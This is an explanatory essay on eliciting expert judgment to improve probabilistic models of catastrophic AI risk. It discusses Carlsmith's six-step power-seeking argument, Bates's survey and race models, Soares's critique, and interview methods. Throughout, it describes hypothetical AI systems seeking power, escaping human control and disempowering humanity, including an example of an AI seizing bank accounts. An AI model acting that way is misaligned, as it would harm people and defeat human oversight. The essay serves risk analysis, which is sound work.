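# Interviewing Experts to Improve Models of Catastrophic AI Risk: Methods, Evidence and Cost

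## What is a model of catastrophic AI risk, and what could an interview add to it?

A model of catastrophic AI risk is an explicit account of how artificial intelligence could lead to a disaster, with a probability for each part. Safety engineers have built such models for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, but the practice is still new in AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which estimates the likelihood and severity of those steps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers of the most advanced systems to do this work with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,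 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what they are.

The events in these models have not happened. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI risk modellers have no such record, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. An omission can therefore remain in a model for years without any observation exposing it. One way to find omissions is to ask other people who have thought hard about the problem. The question is whether interviewing them improves a model more than a careful reading of published work would.

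### Carlsmith's six steps

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, applies the term to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The best-known model of it is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. His argument has six steps, all of which would have to occur by 2070.

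| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
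| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage is a conditional probability, the chance of one event assuming that others have happened. Their product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the six steps or their percentages.

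The model's structure is the steps, their order and the rule that all six must occur. Its parameters are the six percentages. Someone who thinks 40% is too low for step 3 disagrees about a parameter. If they think the catastrophe could happen without step 3, they disagree about the structure, and changing the 40% won't properly express their objection.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the structure

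When Carlsmith put low and high values into the six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were fresh in his mind. All of these estimates assume the same six steps, so they leave out structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model has the right events and connections at all. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) also distinguish structural uncertainty from parameter uncertainty, and note that analysts usually treat the latter well, for example with confidence intervals.

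The structural faults that matter here are mostly small and easy to miss. The simplest is a missing route to disaster. Carlsmith acknowledges that his model omits several. Developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and systems that fall short of his definition might seek power anyway. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind and would add "maybe" a percentage point or two, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. He entirely excludes scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

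A common cause is harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two steps each have a 50% chance and that both depend on how carefully AI companies behave. If the companies are careless, each step has an 80% chance; if they are careful, 20%; and the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance that both steps occur, but the real chance is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. If the first step occurs, the companies are more likely to be careless, so the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 68%.

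Carlsmith's formula can account for correlation between steps, since each of his percentages is conditional on the earlier steps. But he notes that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independent parameters, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

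A single question can sometimes reveal a dependence that a diagram lacks. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, give an example based on meetings with anti-hunger advocates in the United States. The draft diagram had arrows from government benefits and from disposable income to food insecurity, but none between benefits and income. A missing arrow is a claim, which the modeller can check by asking the expert whether knowing a neighbourhood's income tells them anything about its level of benefits. It does, because income determines who is eligible. Wilkerson and Smith simplified the example for teaching, so it shows how such a question works but not how often one succeeds.

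The six-step chain also leaves out the order of events. It has a single deadline and no other dates, but researchers might learn to make AI systems reliably safe either before or after a dangerous one is in use. A later revision of the model that allowed both orders produced a lower estimate. Some steps also combine two claims. Carlsmith's third step is about systems that would seek power because of problems with their objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has separate claims about faulty goals and about the pursuit of power as a means to them. A reader could accept the first claim and doubt the second, but a single percentage for the whole step wouldn't show which one they doubted.

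Carlsmith himself restated the argument in three steps instead of the original six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%. He did not think this removed much bias, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a "serious complaint" that the report is framed around how catastrophe might come about rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer suspects that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem pushes everyone who uses it towards lower estimates.

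### Why published work may leave structure out

Someone could publish that objection because Carlsmith had published a complete model, which few people have done. Touzet and colleagues find that public scenarios of AI harm tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, work on catastrophic risk is still mostly qualitative and tends to convey uncertainty through narrative or a spread of scenarios. Readers can learn what the author of such work fears without learning which events the author thinks depend on which others.

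Experts also share a good deal of their thinking in conversation. Carlsmith thanks twenty-two people for their input on earlier stages of his report, including several who disagree sharply with one another about AI, and in a footnote he credits one point to the philosopher David Chalmers, from whom he first heard it. The report doesn't record how each of the twenty-two would have set out the steps. Official documents can show an even narrower range of opinion. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessments indicate.

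Experts may also know things that nobody has yet combined. In *Causal knowledge engineering*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) built models of COVID-19 between March and July 2020, when reliable data were scarce. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. They chose this approach partly because experts held causal knowledge in unstructured form. Some of it came from elsewhere in medicine, such as how clots form in the lungs. Some of it followed from facts already known, since people may know that A causes B and that B causes C without having noticed that A causes C.

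It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. Doctors in 2020 had patients to observe and a century of physiology to draw on, whereas nobody has watched an AI system disempower humanity. Some of what AI experts have not published may be opinion they could not defend in writing. Still, much of a model like Carlsmith's concerns how companies, governments and engineers behave, and people who work among them may well have seen things that are not in the literature.

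### Expert elicitation and its two jobs

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out and recording experts' judgments, often as probabilities. Knol and colleagues say it makes explicit the "published and unpublished knowledge and wisdom of experts". Researchers can use it to find a model's structure and to supply its numbers.

Knol and colleagues describe several ways an expert can help determine a model's structure. The expert can draw the model, as when researchers asked specialists to construct a probability tree for the causes of cancer. The expert can judge how likely several ready-made models are. Or the expert can provide knowledge from which the analyst later builds the model. In a study of foodborne illness, for example, experts said which foods they would rule out as carriers of a given agent. Any of these can take place in a semi-structured interview, where the interviewer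 has a fixed list of topics but can follow up on the answers. Being able to follow up is the main advantage over a questionnaire, because whoever writes a questionnaire has to know beforehand which events to ask about.

Experts are asked to supply a model's numbers far more often than its structure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has relied on elicitation for longer than most bodies, and its 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* applies to qualitative knowledge as well as to quantities. However, the three pilot projects behind the guidance all elicited parameters. Another NRC report lists scenarios and model-building choices as forms of expert judgment but covers only probability distributions. Wilkerson and Smith complain more generally that there are several established protocols for eliciting probabilities, while finding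 the right structure has received less attention.

The history partly explains this. Formal elicitation grew up at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s, at first for military purposes. Their paper *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes using repeated questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between, to get the most reliable consensus they could from a group. RAND also published an early critique, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, by contrast, nuclear engineers broke reactor accidents down into chains of smaller failures and used expert judgment where data on those failures were missing. Critics wanted firmer rules, and analysts set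 some out for a later reactor study, NUREG-1150. According to *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989), these included a panel with diverse opinions, training against bias and complete documentation. Engineers in this tradition usually already had a diagram of the plant and consulted experts to supply the missing numbers.

### Neglected structure, or needless detail?

AI has no such diagram, and the case for interviews starts from that gap. The argument is that structure is the neglected part of AI risk models and that experts know some of what is missing. Analysts choose a structure before they estimate anything, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the choice is difficult to revisit. Wilkerson and Smith add that people typically hold their beliefs about structure much more securely than their numerical probabilities. If that is true of AI experts, an hour spent asking them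 which events depend on which should yield firmer answers than an hour spent asking for percentages.

The opposing position, that interviews add cost and detail without improving decisions, has support among people who build these models. At the workshop of twenty-two experts behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models. Each new event needs its own estimates, and the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Elicitation is slow and expensive, and experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to calibrate on, so a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy.

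A better estimate also does not always change what anyone should do. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order, so a decision-maker choosing among them loses little by using the cruder model. But some changes to a model's structure do directly affect the choice. In the food example, a model with a single box for all government benefits cannot show what would happen if the government expanded school meals alone. To show that, Wilkerson and Smith have to give child nutrition programmes their own box. The value of interviewing AI experts therefore depends largely on whether the interviews tend to shift the total estimate by a few points or identify new places to intervene.

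## How far can a change of structure move the estimate?

One way to find out how much a model's structure matters is to change it, keep the numbers, and compare the results. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, came close to doing this with Carlsmith's six-step model. Bates's 2022 essay is mainly about uncertainty in the numbers, though its result depends on a structural assumption. In a sequel, Bates changes the structure.

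### A survey of forty-two people

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Bates searched the forums where people worried about AI publish their arguments, looking for models that set out every step to catastrophe and gave each a probability. Ten of the eleven models found were reviews of Carlsmith's report that kept his steps but changed his percentages, so there was in effect only one structure. Bates then surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to get new probabilities for its steps. Forty-two people responded, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

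The survey asked respondents to assume that someone had invented AGI (artificial general intelligence), so Carlsmith's first step is unnecessary. Bates added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
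| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates objects that the 18.7% is calculated from averages, which hide the disagreement among respondents. To represent that disagreement, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random, regardless of whose answers were picked for the other questions, then multiplied the six answers to get one synthetic estimate. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

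Just over half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates's central estimate was 1.6%.

The results lean towards low risk because the answers are multiplied together. Six answers of 60% give a product of 4.7%. Changing one to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to 1.3%, because a probability can't exceed 100% and so the high answer can't make up for the low one. A very low answer is also quite likely to turn up somewhere in six draws. If one answer in ten to each question is very low, 47% of the synthetic estimates will contain at least one.

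This explains only part of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, because the simple average of the same 5,000 estimates is 9.65%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates preferred. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the root and converting the result back. Very low estimates pull this average down sharply. Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected that it is the wrong average for this purpose. One pointed out that the simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% to the total, which is more than 1.6%. Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure. But for someone who wants to know the chance of catastrophe, the objection looks decisive, and 9.65% is the better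 summary of the simulation.

### Steps that rise and fall together

The method draws an answer for each step without regard to who gave the answers for the other steps, so it assumes that the steps are independent. Bates calls it "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

In the earlier example of two 50% steps that both depend on how carefully AI companies behave, the chance of both was 34% instead of 25%. Suppose this hidden factor has a stronger effect, making both steps 90% likely or both 10% likely, with equal chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, so experts surveyed about each step separately would give the same two numbers as before. But the chance of both is now the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%.

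The gap widens as the chain gets longer. Six independent steps at 50% give 1.6% (the match with Bates's estimate is a coincidence), while six steps that all depend on the same hidden factor give 26.6%. Conditioning each step properly on the earlier ones would close the gap, but people find that hard.

A commenter on the forum version used two imaginary respondents to show what can go wrong. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, so her overall estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. The simple average of their overall estimates is 47%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 0.4%. Bates thought 0.4% the better summary, since a simple average hardly distinguishes Aida's one in a million from 1%. The sampling procedure instead mixes their answers. Only one mixture in 32 would take all six answers from the same person, so most of the synthetic estimates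 would describe a view that neither of them holds. The average over all the mixtures is 2.6%.

If people's answers to the six survey questions were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own six answers would give about the same results as mixing answers from different respondents. When Bates tried this at a commenter's suggestion, the simple average rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%. The comparison isn't exact because some respondents had skipped questions. Bates judged that mixing might be lowering the result by about half, but did not consider this a fatal flaw when the uncertainty already spans a factor of ten.

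It is less clear what the mixing removed. This pattern could arise because some respondents are gloomy about everything, in which case the mixing might be an improvement, or because the steps share a cause, in which case it discards information about the world. Which explanation is right depends on why people gave the percentages they did, and that can't be determined from the percentages alone.

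A model can also omit an entire route to catastrophe. In the earlier example, two independent steps gave a 25% chance. Adding an independent route with a 10% chance raises the total to 32.5%, which is one minus the chance that neither route leads to catastrophe, or 1 − (0.75 × 0.90). A new route can only raise the total, and the proportional increase is largest when the original estimate is low. Adding a missing 5% route to a model that gives 5% would raise its estimate to nearly 10%.

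Routes to catastrophe can also share causes. In the version with the hidden factor, the chain has a 41% chance of ending in catastrophe, and adding an independent 10% route raises the total to 46.9%. If the same carelessness also affects the new route, so that its chance is 18% in the bad case and 2% in the good one, the total is only 43.7%, because the new route mostly leads to catastrophe where the chain was already likely to. A newly discovered route may therefore add much less than its own probability.

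### Alignment and catastrophe as a race

Bates's sequel models the order of events. In Carlsmith's model, alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) is either a hard problem or not. Bates added the possibility that the problem is hard but researchers solve it in time. A simulation assigns a date to each of three events: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian regime. The earliest determines the outcome, because in the model an AI catastrophe of this kind can no longer happen once humanity has solved alignment or suffered another disaster.

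To isolate the effect of structure, Bates held the probability of each step at its survey average and varied only the dates, drawing them at random from respondents' answers. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. The median respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that uses only these medians therefore always has alignment arriving a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, and the simulation includes their dates.

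Part of that fall comes from simulated worlds where the AI catastrophe failed to happen only because another disaster came first, so humanity's chance of coming through safely rose by less than the chance of an AI catastrophe fell. The model also assumes that a solution to alignment arrives in a single step and removes the danger completely, which Bates admits may be too strict a definition.

The race model can be used to estimate how much delaying AI would reduce the risk. If AI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024, the estimated risk roughly halves. Carlsmith's chain can't be used this way because it has no dates between the start and the deadline. For a government considering a pause in AI development, being able to estimate the effect of a delay could matter more than the three percentage points.

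Bates lists several ways in which Carlsmith's model is better than the new race model. The race model assumes that time limits alignment research, when the limit might be money or expertise. It also treats the solution as a single event, and a modeller who thinks it will come in stages would find Carlsmith's steps much easier to divide. Neither model handles governments that speed up or slow down funding for alignment as the danger grows. Carlsmith's is abstract enough to avoid a wrong answer here, but the race model makes specific assumptions about dates and could be persuasive but wrong. The race model is also far more complicated than Carlsmith's.

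### Does a chain of steps understate the risk?

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objects to framing the problem as a chain of stages. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) describes a "multi-stage fallacy", in which people who want to be suitably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities and put each stage not too far from 50%. Three such stages give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. If the problem is instead framed so that any one of six things would be enough, the same habit gives about 98%.

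Soares illustrates this with a chain in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival, though he says these are not his own numbers. Soares argues that an analyst should build one chain for survival and another for catastrophe, then reconcile the two, because otherwise the result depends on which outcome the analyst assumed to require every step.

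In replies published alongside the comments, Carlsmith says that some claims really are chains, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The modeller's task is to find out how many separate things have to happen and use that many steps. He also doubts that Soares's survival chain holds as stated, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. The conditions for survival are presumably also correlated, which would raise the 22.5%, just as correlation raises the probability of a chain for catastrophe.

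Bates's survey offers some evidence on this dispute, although Bates did not design it to. Respondents estimated the overall risk directly as well as step by step. The direct estimate averaged 23.2% for the full group, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps gave lower figures, as Soares would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers agree, so the real effect could be larger.

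A change of structure is unlikely to explain most of the distance between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's. Soares put his own numbers (85%, 95% and 95%) into the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and got 77%, while Carlsmith's numbers for the same steps give 5%. Soares would add something for scenarios that the steps leave out, but most of his disagreement is about the probabilities of the steps themselves.

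Several readers of the first Bates essay made a related objection to the 1.6%. One argued that a survey makes the chain's bias worse, because many respondents will stay close to 50% or forget to condition on the earlier steps. That reader suggested building several models and taking a weighted average of their estimates. This would tend to raise a figure as low as 1.6%, which can fall by at most 1.6 points but can rise by far more. For example, with 90% of the weight on a model that gives 1.6% and 10% on one that gives 50%, the average is 6.4%.

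Bates conceded that the chance of AI causing something very bad is substantially higher than 1.6%, and promised to correct wording that had suggested otherwise. But the essay concerned one narrow scenario, in which an AI escapes human control, and Bates thought a less chain-like model might lower the figure for that scenario, for example if it made deliberate misuse easier. Bates also told critics who believe in many routes to catastrophe to publish their own model. The sequel gives Bates some support, since its change of structure did lower the estimate. Doubt about the model's structure is a reason to distrust 1.6%, and probably to go higher, but not every correction will necessarily raise the estimate.

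### The case for small models

Most of these corrections make the model bigger, but the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues report produced a strong argument for keeping it small. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might depend on each other, so Carlsmith's six steps have fifteen such pairs. Describing these dependencies can require further numbers, and if nobody knows those numbers either, modelling the dependencies may be worse than assuming independence.

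Time is also difficult to add to a model. Jackson and colleagues regard it as technically feasible, but warn that it greatly increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty. Bates's race, for example, needs dates as well as probabilities, and the dates came from a small group of people guessing about events decades away. Jackson and colleagues' alternative is to keep each model static and replace it often.

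Workshop participants also largely agreed that the field should expect several models instead of a single comprehensive one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, that is some reason for confidence, and if they don't, the difference shows which assumption matters. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where a weighted average of models does better than the raw collection. But weather forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted in the past. No model of AI catastrophe has such a record, so for now the weights would be another matter of opinion.

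The argument for small models is weaker against adding a single hidden factor, which can replace many separate correlations. A model with six steps and one factor that takes two values needs thirteen numbers, one for the factor and two for each step. Using six probabilities and a correlation for each of the fifteen pairs of steps would take twenty-one. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said he hoped to try versions built around such factors, for example how competently civilisation responds, with catastrophe still possible even if the factor turned out well.

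### How large the effects were

When Bates shortened the chain from six steps to four by merging some of them, very low results became somewhat rarer but the central estimate hardly moved. The table lists this alongside the other changes.

| Change | What it alters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting alignment and other disasters race AI catastrophe | Structure | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Keeping each respondent's answers together | Dependence between steps | 9.65% | 17.3% |
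| Merging six steps into four | Structure | 1.6% | About the same |
| Averaging the odds geometrically | Method of averaging | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Using Soares's percentages in Carlsmith's three steps | Parameters | 5% | 77% |

The changes to structure and dependence moved the estimate by less than a factor of two in either direction. The choice of average moved it sixfold, and one person's different percentages moved it fifteenfold. The evidence is limited, because every row starts from Carlsmith's model and all but the last use the answers of the same forty-two people. The invented examples show that a strong common cause could move the estimate much further, and Bates expected that an expert could easily find a structural effect twice as large as that of the race. Still, structural changes of the size seen here are unlikely to settle the disagreement between a 5% estimate and a 77% one.

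None of these findings required an interview. Bates took the idea for the race from a post by Apart Research, an AI safety group, and worked out its consequences in a spreadsheet. The evidence of correlation came from a reader's suggestion and a recalculation of data that Bates already had. Bates also wrote of lacking the "social capital to get AI experts to speak to me".

The written exchange between Carlsmith and Soares, in which Carlsmith could ask follow-up questions, came closest to an interview. Carlsmith asked which scenarios his steps had missed and suggested three. Soares mostly had in mind one of these, the accidental deployment of a dangerous system that nobody had found attractive to deploy, along with a general allowance for surprises.

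## How does an interview draw out the structure of an expert's thinking?

Carlsmith could ask Soares what was missing from the six steps because both had the steps in front of them. Most experts have never drawn a model, so an interviewer usually has to find out which events they have in mind before asking how the events connect. Two groups working on AI risk have designed interviews that cover part of this process. One has experts sort cards, and the other asks what would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. Older work on Bayesian networks supplies most of the questions that these interviews leave out.

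### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021), a series of eight posts by David Manheim and others, describes the MTAIR project's attempt to map the whole debate about AI catastrophe in one diagram. The diagram has a node for each major hypothesis or crux (a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate), and software can use the nodes' probabilities to calculate the probabilities of various kinds of disaster. The last post explains how the team hoped to involve experts.

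The team borrowed a technique called the pile sort from sociology and anthropology. The interviewer gives the expert cards, each with a term from AI safety, and asks them to group the cards in whatever way helps explain the terms. The expert talks while sorting, writes new cards for anything missing, and copies any card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards are together, how they relate, and whether other people in the field would agree. The session produces a final arrangement of the cards and the interviewer's notes.

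The team put concepts before numbers because experts can interpret the same question differently without noticing. If an interviewer asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, one expert may picture a system that can do every job, another may picture one that can do most jobs cheaply, and a third may think the concept is confused, so an average of their dates would mean little. Researchers also dispute what counts as a "mesa-optimiser", roughly an AI system that develops goals of its own during training. People who don't already worry about mesa-optimisers may be unable to give a useful answer, which would bias the results towards those who do.

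Other fields mostly work in the same order. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Criminal Investigations* (2019) reports that experts can usually convey structure much more faithfully than quantities. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes eliciting the numbers as the most burdensome stage for experts. Nadkarni and Shenoy (2004), in *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*, argue that a network's conclusions are also more sensitive to its structure than to its probabilities. Most of the changes that people have tried on Carlsmith's model suggest the reverse, so the better reason for starting with concepts is that experts find them easier to provide, rather than that they matter more.

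A pile sort doesn't produce a risk model by itself. An expert may put two cards in the same pile because one event causes the other, because both have the same cause, or because both describe the same thing, so the interviewer has to ask which. The team also said it had not worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion.

When the team published the plan, it had tried the pile sorts only internally, and it planned to hold sessions with outside experts only if the feedback was encouraging. The Alignment Forum's listing shows no comments under the post. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), credits a literature review and "engagement with experts", but its abstract does not mention pile sorts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which did interview people, cites MTAIR as an example of learning from the literature.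 A thesis that builds on MTAIR calls the original approach "arduously manual" (*Preface*) and aims to extract models automatically from written arguments (*Context and Theoretical Foundations*). The pile sort is a plausible but unproven way to begin an interview.

### An hour on conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network in which earlier events raise or lower the probability of one final outcome, in this case AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers wanted to find events that forecasters could watch for, but their procedure also draws out part of each expert's model.

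| Minutes | What the interviewer does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Explains conditional trees with a picture, promises confidentiality, mentions a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions, and asks permission to record |
| 5–10 | Asks for the probability of extinction, suitable dates for the tree, and the main forces behind the risk |
| 15–20 | Finds an event for the earliest date |
| 10–15 | Finds one for the second date |
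| 10–15 | Finds one for the third date |
| 5 | Asks, for example, who has influenced the expert most, and whom they respect but disagree with |

The interviewer asks for the opening estimate but not the reasons for it. Some experts hesitate to give a number, and it can help to call it provisional, but the interviewer should press for a single figure that takes everything into account. An expert who says that extinction is very likely if nobody acts has given a conditional probability, which doesn't account for the possibility that somebody may well act. The interviewer then asks about driving forces. This helps the interviewer follow the later answers, and the forces can serve as prompts if the expert gets stuck.

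The interviewer starts with the earliest date and asks what could happen by then that would most increase the expert's estimate of the probability of extinction. If the estimate is already very high, the interviewer may ask what would reduce it. The expert must consider the event at least 10% likely. After five to ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer reads the list back, and the expert picks the best event or joins several with "and" or "or", as long as the result is still a yes-or-no question. The expert adds some detail and then gives a new estimate, assuming the event has happened. The interviewer draws the event and the new estimate on a shared screen. They then repeat the process for a later date, normally with a stronger sign of danger.

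McCaslin and colleagues advise interviewers to leave silences for the expert to fill and to avoid suggesting answers, which is also why any example tree should be about a different subject. They recommend spending the hour after the interview completing the notes, while memory is fresh. In their study, a separate team then turned the events into precise forecasting questions, because experts weren't particularly skilled at writing them and doing so would have used up interview time.

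The interviewers thought the open discussion at the start warmed people up and the picture of the tree helped. Experts were happy to give about an hour at most. Several experts said that moving from one date to the next made them think differently.

But the interviewers had planned too much, between 50 and 70 minutes by their own timings, and they often ran out of time. They stopped asking interviewees to rank other people's events because it took too long. Their original dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 did not suit experts who expected rapid progress. Some early interviews yielded less as a result, so they began to let each person choose the dates. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events instead of more probable ones, perhaps partly because of how the interviewers asked. Some, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and the team, which needed forecasting questions,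 sometimes could not use their answers. But an expert who resists the format may have a model that doesn't fit it, so an interviewer studying the structure of experts' thinking should write down the objection.

The team also regretted not asking how likely each event was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives extinction a 10% chance and would raise this to 25% if a certain event happened. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 8.3% if the event was 10% likely, or to about 3.6% if it was 30% likely. If the expert says the event is 50% likely, the answers contradict each other, because half of 25% is already more than 10%. An interviewer with all three numbers can see the contradiction and ask which number to change. The researchers added the missing question to their published sample script, and in a later survey they automatically checked answers for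 this contradiction.

They remained unsure whether to start with the earliest date or work backwards from the latest. The two orders would probably bring out different events. Working backwards has an advantage for risk modelling because it begins with the different ways the disaster could happen. The default interview instead follows one path of rising danger, so an expert who fears five routes may describe only one.

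A conditional tree also shows which events would change an expert's estimate, but those events need not cause the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask about causes. Suppose an expert's estimate of catastrophe rises after an AI system seizes control of some bank accounts. The incident might make catastrophe more likely by giving the system money, or it might only show that such systems were already more dangerous than the expert had thought. In the second case, freezing the accounts would not reduce the danger. A forecaster can use the incident as a warning sign either way, but someone choosing a policy needs to know which explanation the expert believes.

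### Questions that test the diagram

Researchers who study how people understand risks begin with open questions, then ask more specific ones. Oregon Sea Grant's *Mental Models Interviewing*, a guide for officials and researchers, compares the task to finding out which pieces someone sees in a model-aeroplane box and how they think the pieces fit together. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Mental Models Interviews*, treat the interview as the first step, followed by structured methods of confirming the results.

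Nadkarni and Shenoy illustrate the whole process with a graduate student who was deciding whether to buy a 1995 Honda Accord. The interviewer asks which factors matter, picks out phrases from the answer, such as "condition of car parts", and asks about each one until the student has nothing to add. Two people then search the transcript for causal statements, looking for words like "because" and "leads to", and draw each statement as an arrow from cause to effect. They agree on a single name for phrases that mean the same thing and check each name with the student.

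When the student saw the resulting map, they added three arrows, including one from the car's mileage to its performance. Presumably they had known all along that mileage matters but hadn't thought to mention it. Because a missing arrow counts as a claim that there is no direct link, the interviewer has to ask whether the expert believes that or just didn't mention the link.

Interviewers ask about one connection at a time, because there are too many possible diagrams for an expert to choose from a list. Three events allow 25 diagrams and five allow 29,281 (Nane, *Structural elicitation for BNs*, 2017). Most of the questions below adapt the mainly medical examples in a textbook chapter, *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*.

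| What the interviewer wants to find | Question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| A missing route | Suppose the disaster happened, but nothing on this diagram did. What happened instead? | A new event with an arrow to the disaster |
| A safeguard | Could anything stop a stolen AI system from doing serious harm? | Arrows to the harm from both the theft and the safeguard |
| A dependence | If you learned that X had happened, would you change your estimate of Y? | A connection of some kind, direct or indirect |
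| An indirect link | If you already knew about Z, would X still tell you anything about Y? | If not, no direct arrow between X and Y |
| A common cause | Would anything make both X and Y more likely? | A new event with arrows to both |
| Competing explanations | X and Y could each explain Z. If Z happened and you learned that X was true, would you become less sure of Y? | If so, arrows from X and Y to Z |

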